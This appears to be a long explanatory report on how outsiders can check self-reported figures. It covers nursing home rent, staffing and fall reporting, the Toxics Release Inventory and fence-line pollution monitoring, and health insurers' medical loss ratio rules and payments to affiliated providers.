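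The minimum limits the most extreme rents. Fulton Commons, a home on Long Island, spent nearly a third of its 2020 revenue on rent to a related company, according to KFF Health News. A home paying that much rent could not spend 70% of its revenue on care without losing money. New York's attorney general sued the owners, alleging that the rent was grossly inflated. The home had paid nearly $10 million, and the attorney general's auditor put the property's expenses below $6 million. The owners' lawyers called the allegations one-sided.

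A spending minimum also gives owners a new reason to inflate the price of care itself. If a home buys laundry, meals or nursing from a sister company, a higher price raises the share it reports spending on care without changing the care. New York excludes 15% of what a home spends on contracted nurses, so hiring them through a sister agency raises that share only if the agency charges at least about 18% more than it would cost to employ the same nurses directly. A markup as large as the one estimated for rent in Illinois, equivalent to 56% above cost, would be more than enough.

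Illinois homes seldom did this with care costs. They rarely bought nursing from related parties, and the estimated markup on therapy was 2% of the payments, too small to distinguish from zero. Gandhi and Olenski suggest that overcharging for therapy may be too risky, because CMS could check the amount of therapy against insurance claims and residents' records. Illinois homes had less reason to inflate care costs than homes facing a spending minimum would, so the result does not rule out the practice in New York.

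New York introduced a staffing requirement alongside its spending rules. Each home must provide an average of 3.5 hours of nursing care per resident per day, and the state checks this against payroll data. Paying a sister company more for the same nurses does not help a home meet the requirement.

### Payroll records replace staffing forms

Until 2018, CMS rated nursing homes' staffing on figures that the homes supplied themselves. These figures covered a short period around the annual inspection and were rarely audited. Homes now submit daily staffing hours based on payroll and other records that CMS can audit. CMS has collected this information since 2016 and used it in its star ratings since April 2018, according to Vanderbilt Health.

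Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski compared the staffing reported on the forms with payroll data from April 2017 to March 2018 at 15,399 homes. McKnight's reported in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* that 70% of homes had claimed more staff on the forms than their payroll showed. The discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes and smallest at government-run ones.

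Some of the gap may have come from accurate answers about an unusual week. In VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski says the payroll figures were likely lower because homes were no longer reporting from their own estimates, and because the old forms covered a time when staffing was abnormally high due to the inspection. A manager who brought in extra nurses for the inspectors could fill in the form truthfully and still mislead anyone who took it to describe the whole year.

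Daily records also showed that staffing fell at weekends, which the old forms could not have shown. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that homes provided an average of 3.85 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.66 hours from registered nurses. Total staffing was about 17% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and registered nurse staffing was 38% lower. The weekly average therefore considerably overstated the registered nurse care available to residents at weekends.

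Averaging payroll hours over three months can conceal days with too few nurses. The hours also show little about how well staff used them, or whether residents see the same people each week. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* reports that CMS's official turnover figures, which also rely on payroll data, miss a growing number of short-term workers. But a home would need matching payroll records to overstate its hours, so scheduling more nurses is the easier way to improve the figure.

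Inspectors did not reliably identify the homes with too few staff. *The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation* compares homes' staffing with a benchmark based on how much care their residents needed. Total nursing staff was below the benchmark in 60% of inspections. Inspectors cited homes for insufficient nursing staff in only about 3% of inspections, and the rate was nearly the same for homes above and below the benchmark. Inspectors may have judged the care they saw rather than counted hours, but a family could not assume that a home without a citation had enough staff.

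Inspection findings also have to reach the public. In April 2023 the federal health department's inspector general reported that Care Compare, a website families use to look up nursing homes, was missing at least one problem recorded by outside inspectors for 67 of 100 sampled homes, according to the trade publication PatientEngagementHIT.

### Falls in the hospital's records

About half of nursing home residents fall each year. When a fall causes a major injury, such as a broken hip or bleeding around the brain, the home's own staff must record it in a standard assessment of the resident. CMS uses these assessments to calculate the fall rate that families see on Care Compare. The rate also counts towards a home's star rating, so homes have a reason to leave falls unrecorded.

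The health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) checked the assessments against hospitals' claims for Medicare payment, which the homes did not control. These claims include codes for a patient's injury and often for its cause. The investigators searched claims from July 2022 to June 2023 for patients admitted with a major injury from a fall. They then identified those whom a nursing home had discharged within a day of the admission, and checked whether the home's assessment mentioned a fall with major injury.

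HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (September 2025) identified 42,236 such falls and found that homes had failed to report 18,369 of them. HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026), a presentation based on a slightly larger count of the falls, reported that 1,911 residents died during the hospital stay after their fall.

The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls. Where Care Compare showed serious falls among no more than 2% of long-stay residents, homes left out almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital claims. Where the published rate was 5% or more, they left out about a third. One large home in New York had 13 of these falls and reported three. Its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had five stars.

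Some of this pattern is automatic, because a home that leaves out falls lowers its own published rate. Sorting homes by that rate will put many poor reporters in the lowest group even if every home is equally dangerous, so the pattern does not prove that all the homes with low rates were unsafe. But a low rate is nearly useless to a family, who cannot tell from it whether a home is careful or fails to report falls.

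Correcting for unreported falls could shrink the differences between homes, as a rough calculation shows. If a home with a published rate of 2% reports a third of its falls, its true rate is 6%. If one with a published rate of 6% reports two-thirds, its true rate is 9%, which is one and a half times the first home's rate rather than three times. HHS OIG did not attempt to correct the published rates in this way, because they also include falls that did not lead to a hospital stay and residents without Medicare. The published rates also cover only long-stay residents. Homes failed to report 27% of these residents' falls, compared with 54% for residents who stayed 100 days or less.

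The star ratings did not identify which homes reported honestly. Five-star homes failed to report 45% of falls, and one-star homes failed to report 43%.

HHS OIG did not investigate why homes left falls out. For-profit homes failed to report 45% of the falls, nonprofit homes 39% and government-owned homes 33%. This pattern fits a financial motive, but profit cannot be the whole explanation, since nonprofit and government-owned homes also left falls out. Some omissions are probably due to neglect, because doctors may not diagnose a fracture until after the resident has left, and the home is then supposed to go back and correct its assessment. Local training or inspection practices may also matter, since the share of unreported falls ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC.

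Hospital claims are an imperfect check too. Hospitals do not have to record the cause of an injury, so the investigators probably missed some falls. But hospitals file claims to get paid, and they gain nothing by protecting a nursing home's rating.

### Adding hospital claims to the published rate

CMS had warning of the problem from a 2020 study by Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, which found that only 57.5% of the major falls recorded in claims appeared in nursing homes' assessments, almost exactly the proportion that HHS OIG found later. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) used similar methods and found that agencies caring for people in their own homes had not reported 55% of serious falls.

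CMS accepted the inspector general's recommendations to make the data on falls more complete and to consider similar repairs to other measures. It has started a program to audit some homes' medical records, and it hired contractors to redesign the fall rate. RTI International's *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025), the technical report on the new version, first counts serious falls recorded in the assessments, as before. It then adds residents whose assessment mentions a fall but no major injury, if a hospital claim shows a major injury. Finally, it adds residents for whom a hospital claim shows both a fall and a major injury, even if the home recorded neither.

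| Falls counted | Average share of residents with a serious fall | Homes with no serious falls |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments only | 3.67% | 11.61% |
| Plus injuries found in claims | 4.17% | 8.72% |
| Plus falls found only in claims | 9.36% | 1.48% |

More than 90% of the increase came from the third step. Not all of it represents falls that homes should have reported as serious under the old rules, because the new version also uses a broader list of injuries and, unlike HHS OIG's study, includes emergency department visits. Even so, the number of homes that could claim a perfect record fell by almost 90%.

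The new rate is also somewhat less subject to chance. RTI International randomly split each home's residents into two groups and compared the groups' fall rates, which should agree if the rate captures something lasting about the home. Agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which still leaves a lot of noise in any one home's rate. In HHS OIG's study, 69% of homes had three or fewer serious falls in the year, too few to rank them with confidence.

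Families could not yet rely on the corrected fall measure in 2026. As of March, the star ratings still used the old fall rate and CMS had given no date for replacing it, according to LeadingAge Minnesota's *The Future of the Falls with Major Injury Quality Measure* (2026). HHS OIG lists both of its recommendations as unimplemented and expects an update in January 2027. CMS has moved faster on the rating for long-term use of antipsychotic drugs, which also depended on homes' assessments. That rating began to include insurance claims in January 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*.

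### Which figures outsiders could trust

The payroll-based hours are the best guide to differences between homes. They cover every day of the year, and Williams and colleagues found that homes with more staff tended to have better inspection ratings. Hospital claims are a much more complete record of harm from falls than assessments are, but they are harder to interpret as a measure of care.

The sources disagree about whether well-staffed homes have fewer falls. HHS OIG's companion study of the same hospital claims found that serious falls were more common in homes with fewer nurses and lower star ratings, according to AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*. RTI International expected the redesigned rate to show the same relationship but found a weak correlation of 0.15 in the opposite direction. RTI International looked only at long stays, while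 HHS OIG also included short ones. RTI International did not adjust for how frail or mobile each home's residents were, and a home with more residents who can walk may have more falls. Even a complete count of falls would need this adjustment before families could use it to compare homes.

Costs are the least trustworthy of the three, at least as a measure of profit, but not all spending figures are easy to distort. The same cost reports showed almost no markup on therapy, which CMS could check, and a large markup on management, which is hard to measure independently. Investigators also found the errors in staffing hours and falls by checking them against records kept for other purposes, to pay nurses or bill Medicare. The type of figure, whether money, conduct or harm, mattered less than whether such a record existed and whether anyone compared the figure with it.

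CMS (2026) gave homes another reason to protect their ratings when it announced in July that some five-star homes would qualify for shorter inspections with fewer inspectors, starting in September. About 12% of homes were expected to qualify at first. To qualify, a five-star home must also submit accurate data, have had no recent change of owner, and have no citations for harm or substandard care in its last round of inspections. Inspectors will still visit at least every 15 months and can do a full inspection if they receive complaints. As long as the stars depend partly on falls that homes report themselves, leaving out a fall can help a home qualify for a lighter inspection.

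## Pollution: environmental spending in company accounts and the Toxics Release Inventory

Large American manufacturers also report both spending and results, but to different agencies. They disclose major spending on pollution controls to investors in their accounts, and a public database shows how many pounds of toxic chemicals each factory released. Researchers have tested the release figures much more thoroughly than the spending figures, partly because anyone with the right instruments can measure pollution outside the factory fence.

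The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to describe any material effect of environmental rules on their capital spending, including what they expect to spend on pollution-control equipment. An effect is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the company's managers make the first judgement about that. *The Greening of GAAP* (2004), an article in the magazine CFO, gives an example. American Electric Power, a large utility, estimated in its annual report that it would need $1.2 billion over the next two years to comply with sulfur dioxide rules and $500 million to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions.

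The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects data for the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) from individual plants. A plant in a covered industry with at least ten full-time employees must report every year on each listed chemical that it manufactures or processes in amounts above 25,000 pounds, or otherwise uses in amounts above 10,000 pounds. Some chemicals have much lower thresholds, such as 10 pounds for mercury. The report gives the pounds released to air, water and land, and the pounds sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling. The list now covers 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, according to *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, but must state the main method they used.

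### What investors made of the spending

Anyone can compare a company's spending forecast with its later accounts. In a 2005 research note, Dennis Patten did this for projected environmental capital spending and found that companies usually spent less than they had projected. A single shortfall can have an innocent explanation, as at PG&E, but honest forecasting errors should make some projections too high and others too low. A general tendency to overstate suggests that companies benefited from high projections.

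Cho, Freedman and Patten (2012), in *Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures*, concluded that companies disclose environmental capital spending strategically, to deal with political and regulatory pressure. Companies can also leave the figures out. Repetto (2004), in *Protecting investors and the environment through financial disclosure*, reported that companies had not fully complied with the rules on environmental disclosure and that regulators had not enforced them vigorously.

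Even accurate figures for past spending were hard to interpret. In *The market valuation of environmental capital expenditures by pulp and paper companies*, Clarkson, Li and Richardson (2004) studied firms that had together spent $8.7 billion on environmental capital projects between 1989 and 2000. They found that the stock market valued this spending as an investment that would bring future benefits for low-polluting firms, but not for high-polluting ones.

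The study's explanation is that low polluters do more than the rules require, while high polluters do the minimum. Suppose two paper companies each report spending $40 million on pollution controls. One already meets its limits comfortably and spends the money on equipment that recovers chemicals it used to buy. The other is replacing old equipment to avoid a fine, and will have to spend more when the limits tighten. To tell them apart, an investor needs to know how much each one pollutes, which the TRI reports.

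Investors also seemed to take into account what high polluters would have to spend in the future. Clarkson and colleagues estimated that these firms faced an average of $560 million in future pollution-control costs that did not appear on their balance sheets, equal to 16.6% of their stock market value. The estimate depends on what investors believed, and they may have misjudged the costs. Even so, it suggests that someone who read only the accounts would have missed a large cost that information about pollution helped to reveal.

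### The first release figures and the later decline

The EPA released the first TRI data in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) examined how journalists and investors reacted. The more pollution a firm had reported, the more likely journalists were to write about it. Nearly three-quarters of the reported releases came from publicly held companies, so the study could also test for an effect on share prices. It measured abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return predicted from its usual relationship with the market. By this measure, the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out.

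The loss shows that investors learned something new from the figures, but they may have been reacting to the prospect of lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity as much as to the pollution itself. Their response has also differed between industries, according to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013).

Regulators also used the figures. Li (2024), in *Increased transparency can empower regulators to look more closely*, found that plants that started reporting to the TRI received 27% more inspections than plants that did not have to report. The increase was much larger for plants with worse records, but no larger in places with higher voter turnout or more educated residents, where political pressure was likely to be stronger. Li therefore concludes that inspectors were responding to the information itself.

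Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995. EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2017* (2019) reports a 7% decline from 2007 to 2017, but a 37% decline without metal mining. The total is measured in pounds, and mines handle so much metal-bearing rock that changes in mining can hide improvements in other industries. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports a further decrease for 2023.

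Factories also had reasons other than disclosure to pollute less. Electric utilities contributed most to the decline from 2007 to 2017, when many coal plants closed or installed new controls. EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), a collection of workshop papers, describes a survey from the early 1990s in which plants most often gave regulatory compliance and employee health as their reasons for cutting releases.

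A drop in pounds released can also leave people in more danger. A plant that replaces 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 500 pounds of a potent carcinogen cuts its reported releases by 95%. If the carcinogen is not on the list, the plant appears to have eliminated its releases. The EPA has a model that weights releases by toxicity and exposure, but it still depends on accurately reported pounds.

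### Comparing the reports with air monitors

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, tested whether reported declines in plants' air emissions were real by comparing them with chemical concentrations at EPA monitors. When plants reported large drops, the measured concentrations did not always fall by a similar amount.

Some of the mismatch may have arisen because monitors also detect chemicals from traffic, homes and small workshops, which the TRI does not cover. Peng and colleagues compared TRI air emissions of six chemicals with a broader EPA inventory that includes such sources, and the TRI totals were lower in almost every case. A factory could therefore cut its emissions substantially without much effect on the readings from a monitor beside a busy road.

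De Marchi and Hamilton also looked for signs of invented or careless numbers. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that start with the digit *d* as

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

so about 30% should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make up numbers or round them to convenient values tend to disturb this pattern. Where the monitor readings for a chemical showed a steadily falling pattern of first digits, the study expected the plants' reports to show one too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and the study concluded that plants were not estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately.

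The digit test cannot distinguish fraud from crude estimation. It can also miss large errors. If every plant reported half its true emissions, the data would still pass, because halving every number in a set that follows Benford's law leaves the pattern intact.

### Plants that drop below the threshold

Reporting thresholds can make releases disappear from the inventory even when every report is accurate. Suppose the paint factory uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900. Its releases have fallen by 5%, but it no longer has to report them, so its published figure falls by 100%. Because the threshold applies to the amount used, this would happen even if the factory's releases had risen.

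Federal data do not show whether a plant that stopped reporting a chemical gave it up or just cut its use below the reporting threshold. Massachusetts has better evidence because the state also requires plants to report how much they use, and its form includes an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used these records to estimate how much of the state's apparent decline came from plants falling below the thresholds. An earlier version of the study, in the EPA workshop collection, sets out the calculations.

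Between 1990 and 1999, plants stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times. They answered the optional question about why in about a third of these cases. Plants said in two-thirds of their answers that they still used the chemical but had fallen below the reporting threshold, and in only about a fifth that they had not used it that year, had replaced it or had eliminated it. For the plants that gave no answer, Bennear predicted the reason from their industry, their releases, the year, and how far above the threshold they had been.

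Nobody knows how much the plants below the threshold went on releasing, so the study compared three assumptions.

| Assumed releases after a plant fell below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 | Share of the reported fall due to missing reports |
|---|---|---|
| None, as the published totals imply | 53.9% | 0% |
| Fell by about 5% a year, like those of other plants | 36.4% | 33% |
| Stayed at the last reported level | 30.9% | 43% |

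The assumption that plants kept releasing the amount they last reported is meant as an upper limit, but some evidence supports it. In 287 cases, a plant dropped below the threshold and later started reporting the chemical again, and its releases were then 796 pounds higher on average than when it had stopped reporting. Plants that never returned may have made larger cuts. The estimate depends more on the predictions for plants that did not say whether they had fallen below the threshold. If the study counts only plants that said they had, missing reports explain at most 15% of the decline.

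Missing releases affected the plants' rankings more than the overall trend. When Bennear sorted plants into four groups by their releases, adding the highest estimate of missing releases moved 45% of them to a different group. It moved 66% of the plants in the cleanest group and 24% of those in the dirtiest. Counting only the plants that answered the question reduces these figures to 33% and 7%. The rankings were therefore more reliable for identifying the worst polluters than the cleanest plants, much as a low published fall rate revealed little about a nursing home.

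It is less clear how much of this was gaming. Plants that had been close to the threshold were more likely to fall below it, as we would expect if managers aimed for it. But year-to-year variation in chemical use would have the same effect, because a small drop can take a plant from 10,400 pounds to below 10,000. The state also encouraged plants to use fewer toxic chemicals, and some probably did.

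The national effect is uncertain too, because Massachusetts plants release far less on average than plants elsewhere. The EPA's 2001 decision to lower the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds gives a better idea of how much federal thresholds can leave out. The number of plants reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose from 374 million to 443 million pounds. Plants that had not reported lead the year before accounted for 33.5 million pounds of the increase. They made up at least three-quarters of the plants on the new list but only about 8% of the pounds. The old threshold had left out a modest share of the national total, but people living near one of those plants had no inventory figure for its lead releases.

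The new rule may also have made the reports more accurate. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used digit tests to compare reports from before and after the change, and found a significant improvement. But the digits may have changed partly because thousands of new plants began reporting, and not only because existing plants took more care.

### Estimates and measurements at the fence

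Most pollution from a large chemical or steel plant escapes from thousands of valves, joints and tanks, rather than from one chimney that an engineer can test. Plants often estimate these leaks with emission factors, which are standard amounts that the EPA expects a type of equipment or process to release, so a badly maintained valve may get the same factor as a new one.

Other methods can produce wrong figures even when a plant is honest. In a mass balance, a plant takes the amount of a chemical it bought and subtracts what it can account for. Suppose the paint factory buys 100,000 pounds of solvent, calculates that 98,000 pounds left in its paint, and reports the remaining 2,000 pounds as released. If only 96,000 pounds left in the paint, the factory's figure for the paint is off by about 2%, but it has reported only half its true release. Peng and colleagues cite a Japanese survey in which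 mass-balance estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In the same survey, about half the figures from direct monitoring were judged unreliable because plants had measured too rarely.

The best evidence on American plants comes from temporary monitors that the EPA required 20 plants to install around their boundaries. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* (2025) compared the readings with the EPA's predictions, which the agency had made by putting each plant's estimated emissions into a model of how wind spreads pollution. Of the 37 sets of readings that could be compared, 36 were higher than predicted.

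Some levels were far higher than predicted. Benzene at the edge of U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works, near Pittsburgh, was 37 times the predicted level. At a Dow plant in Louisiana, vinyl chloride was 156 times the predicted level and ethylene dichloride 1,033 times. Ten of the 20 plants would have violated standards that the EPA adopted in 2024.

ProPublica treats the gaps as proof that plants underestimated their emissions, but the EPA told ProPublica's reporters that it had not determined the cause. The model might predict concentrations that are too low, and other factories clustered around the Dow plant could have added to the readings there. *Ambient Measurements of Hazardous Air Pollutants in the United States* (Padilla, Peters and colleagues, 2024) also found that measurements routinely exceeded the predictions of such models, which could mean that the emissions data, the models or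 both are inaccurate. Comparing measurements with model predictions also does not test TRI filings directly, although TRI reports may rely on the same emission factors.

Oil refineries provide some evidence that the emissions were part of the problem. About a decade ago, the EPA required them to monitor benzene at their fences and reduce emissions if levels were too high. One refinery in New Mexico measured more than 100 times the level that the EPA had predicted from its earlier reports. Its benzene levels then fell sharply in four years, which an error in the model could not have caused, and by 2022 it met the standard. Cary Secrest, a former EPA inspector, told ProPublica that he did not think companies were underestimating on purpose, because an accurate estimate was impossible without measurements.

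Peng and colleagues tested TRI filings more directly by checking coal plants' reported mercury emissions against the fuel they burned. Even with advanced controls, a plant burning 50 trillion British thermal units of coal in a year should release at least 1.5 pounds of mercury. After 2009, some plants reported less mercury than expected for their fuel use, even assuming the best controls. The researchers call this preliminary evidence of underestimation because they had to match emissions and fuel records by location, and a wrong match could make a plant's emissions look implausibly low.

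Researchers can also measure pollution without a company's cooperation. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, sampled air at three residential sites in Port Neches and Groves, Texas, with scientists from Johns Hopkins University and Aerodyne Research. Average levels of ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, over five days were between 50 and 172 parts per trillion. The EPA's upper limit for acceptable cancer risk corresponds to lifetime exposure to 11 parts per trillion. The samples gave residents a figure that did not depend on a company's estimates, but five days of sampling cannot establish lifetime exposure or show how much any one plant had failed to report.

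### Which figure outsiders could check

Despite their faults, the release figures were more informative to outsiders than the spending figures. Each is for a specific plant, chemical and year, so a resident can ask about a particular factory and a researcher can look for a change in the air nearby. They can't do this with a company-wide spending figure. An outsider can compare planned spending with later spending, but the company produces both figures and decides which projects count as environmental, as with the paint factory's roof.

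EPA staff compare TRI reports each year with wastewater monitoring reports, records of hazardous waste shipments and the agency's national emissions inventory, and contact plants about possible errors. But if a plant used the same emission factor for two reports, the reports will agree even if both are wrong.

An independent record can also reveal errors that make a plant look worse than it is. NACWA, an association of public sewage utilities, published a comparison of TRI reports with the utilities' own monitoring of industrial wastewater. Some plants had reported releases of acids that they had used to neutralize wastewater, when they should have reported zero.

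Companies may be able to game outside measurements too, if they know when someone will take them. Many government air monitors run only on certain days, and the EPA publishes the schedule. In September 2025 the agency's inspector general found that nearly 36% of sites with such monitors had worse air when the monitors were off (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring*, 2025). The inspector general suggested that some polluters might be timing their emissions to avoid the monitors, but the difference alone does not prove it.

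Continuous monitors at the fence would leave fewer gaps, and the EPA's 2024 rules would have required them at more than 130 plants. The agency estimated the cost of monitoring for coke plants at about $107,000 a year, not counting repairs to any leaks the monitors found. In March 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the rules, and by the time of ProPublica's report President Trump had given about 50 chemical plants, including the Dow plant in Louisiana, two-year exemptions.

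## When a reported spending share becomes a minimum: US health insurers and Indian companies

The law set no minimum for the pollution-control budgets in company accounts, so a company could report a small budget without penalty. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend a set share of their premiums on medical care and to refund customers if they spend less. India has required large companies since 2014 to spend 2% of their profits on social purposes or explain why they did not. These rules do not concern safety, but they show how companies respond when a law attaches consequences to a spending share.

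### How the medical loss ratio works

Insurers traditionally call the money they pay out in claims a loss, and the medical loss ratio is roughly the share of premiums that they pay out in this way. Under the federal rule,

medical loss ratio = (claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

Claims are the bills that the insurer pays to doctors, hospitals and pharmacies. Quality improvement includes programs to reduce medical errors or keep patients from returning to hospital. Insurers are allowed to count this spending so that the rule does not discourage it. The minimum ratio is 80% for policies sold to individuals and small employers and 85% for those sold to large employers. An insurer below the minimum must pay its customers the difference.

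Suppose an insurer collects $104 million from individual customers and pays $4 million of it in taxes and fees. Of the remaining $100 million, it spends $75 million on claims, $1 million on quality improvement and $14 million on administration, and keeps $10 million as profit. Its ratio is 76%, and it has several ways to comply.

| Response | Ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing and pay a $4 million rebate | 76 / 100 = 76% | $6 million |
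| Cut premiums by $5 million | 76 / 95 = 80% | $5 million |
| Pay $4 million more in claims | 80 / 100 = 80% | $6 million |
| Relabel $4 million of administration as quality improvement | 80 / 100 = 80% | $10 million |

Legislators wanted insurers to lower premiums, but that is the least profitable response in the table. Relabelling is the most profitable, although the insurer would have to report five times as much spending on quality improvement as before, which a regulator might question.

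Paying more in claims can be more profitable for the insurer than paying the rebate, because keeping claims low costs money. Insurers employ people to negotiate prices with hospitals and to check whether treatments are necessary. Suppose this insurer saves $2 million by doing less of that work, and its claims rise by $4 million as a result. It now meets the minimum with a profit of $8 million, which is $2 million more than if it had paid the rebate. Without the rule, the same decision would have reduced its profit by $2 million.

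The rule also limits administration and profit only as a share of premiums. An insurer at exactly 80% has $1 left for administration and profit for every $4 it pays in claims. If its claims and premiums both rise by 10%, so does the amount left for administration and profit.

### Insurers raised their costs

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, studied how insurers responded, using their yearly filings from 2005 to 2013, before larger reforms changed the market in 2014. They compared insurers whose ratios averaged below the minimum in the five years before the rule with insurers that already met it or were exempt as nonprofits. The five-year average mattered because an insurer with unusually healthy customers in one year will probably have a higher ratio the next year even if the law doesn't change.

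In the market for individual customers, the low-ratio insurers raised their ratios by 7.3 percentage points relative to the others, nearly enough to close their average gap of about eight points. They did so mainly by paying more in claims, which rose by about 7% per customer on average over the three years, and by more than 11% in 2013. In the employer market, where most insurers were already closer to the minimum, the estimated increase was only 2% and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

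Premiums for individual customers may have fallen slightly in 2011, but by 2013 the estimated effect was less than 1%. That estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of nearly 8% to a rise of about 6%, so some customers may have paid less than they would have without the rule. The evidence that claims rose is much stronger than the evidence that premiums stayed the same.

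Relabelling office costs as quality improvement explains little of the change. Cicala and colleagues left quality improvement out of their measure of claims, so relabelling could not have raised that measure, and quality improvement was only about 1% of premiums. Administrative spending at the low-ratio insurers fell by about 13%, as we would expect if they put less effort into holding down claims. But detailed figures for these costs began only in 2010, too late to show whether the decline had already started.

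Claims could also have risen because customers were sicker, since the same reform let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until they were 26 and made some preventive care free. The study found no clear increase in the low-ratio insurers' enrollment. Even if enrollment had grown by 20%, near the top of the plausible range, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than the existing ones to explain a 7% rise in claims, and young adults usually cost less.

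The study could not determine whether patients benefited from the extra claims. Insurers may have covered a larger part of each bill, so that patients paid less, or they may have accepted higher prices from hospitals. Either would raise the ratio by the same amount.

Under the federal rule, insurers paid customers over $1 billion in rebates for 2011 and nearly $2.8 billion by the end of 2015. The 2011 rebates came to about $35 per person in the individual market and $10 in the employer market. Before the rule, 29 states had their own minimum ratios, but the median was only 65%. Regulators mostly applied these minimums to forecasts when approving premiums, rather than enforcing them against insurers' actual results. The federal minimum was much harder to ignore because insurers that missed it automatically owed rebates.

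CMS, which administers both the rule and Medicare, has claimed larger savings than the rebates. Cicala and colleagues explain that CMS takes insurers' current claims and calculates what premiums would have been at their old ratios. Once the insurer in the example has raised its spending on claims and quality improvement to $80 million, its old ratio of 76% implies premiums of $105.3 million. CMS would count this as a saving of $5.3 million, though customers still pay $100 million. It in effect assumes that claims would have risen even without the rule.

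### Payments to an insurer's own doctors

An insurer can also raise its claims by overpaying a related company, as many Illinois nursing homes appear to have done with rent. Suppose the parent of the insurer in the example owns a medical group, which raises its charges from $36 million to $40 million for the same care. The insurer's ratio rises to 80%, so it owes no rebate, and its profit falls to $6 million. The medical group earns $4 million more, so the parent still makes $10 million from the insurer's customers.

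These payments count because regulators calculate the ratio for the insurer, not for its parent. Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses* explains that the rules treat spending at a related business as claims even if some of it becomes profit for the parent. The medical group has no minimum ratio of its own.

UnitedHealth Group is the largest example. It owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare and a health services business called Optum, which has more than 90,000 affiliated doctors. The news site STAT reported that after the 2010 reform the company adopted a strategy of buying medical practices, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Reports show health insurers skirt medical loss ratio rules* (2025). Brookings' *Mapping vertical integration in US health insurance* uses the company's accounts to show that Optum Health, the part of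 Optum that provides care, took in $100.5 billion in 2025, $63.6 billion of it from related companies. At Humana, another large insurer, the non-insurance businesses received nearly 79% of their revenue from related companies.

A high share does not prove that anyone is overcharging. Kaiser Permanente has long combined insurance with its own hospitals and doctors. An insurer that owns its clinics may coordinate care better or avoid paying an outside company's markup. An outsider needs to know the prices to detect overcharging.

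Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, used the prices that federal rules require insurers to disclose. They calculated the ratio of what UnitedHealthcare paid Optum's doctors to what it paid other doctors, and compared it with the same ratio for competing insurers. The comparison accounts for the possibility that Optum's doctors charge every insurer high prices, perhaps because they work in expensive areas. UnitedHealthcare's ratio was 17% higher than its competitors'. If competitors paid Optum 10% more than other doctors, for example, UnitedHealthcare would pay it about 29% more. In markets where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the business, its ratio was 61% higher.

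The larger gap in those markets fits the theory that insurers are avoiding the rule. An insurer with many competitors may be unable to charge enough above its costs to fall below the minimum. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers argued that an insurer with few competitors has more to gain by moving profit to its doctors, because the rule is more likely to limit its profit.

UnitedHealth rejected the findings. It said that it pays Optum in line with other providers in the market, and that the study used data selectively and relied on biased funders (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The funders were the Commonwealth Fund and Arnold Ventures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers*. The same article reported that UnitedHealthcare paid doctors outside Optum 38% more than other major insurers did, so the gap did not arise because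 it paid independent doctors unusually little. But Arnold and Fulton describe prices and do not establish a motive. They suggest that UnitedHealth might also favour Optum to weaken competing practices.

Evidence from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare, is less clear. These plans have a minimum loss ratio of 85%. Using data from 2016 to 2019, Brookings found that a plan spent about 1.4% more on each member when the share of its spending that went to related businesses was 10 percentage points higher. By the same estimate, the plan's average profit was about 40% lower, at $199 per member instead of $339, but its parent company could have collected the difference elsewhere. Plans that relied more on related businesses may have differed in other ways. They also generally had lower loss ratios, the opposite of what we would expect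 if they were simply inflating their claims.

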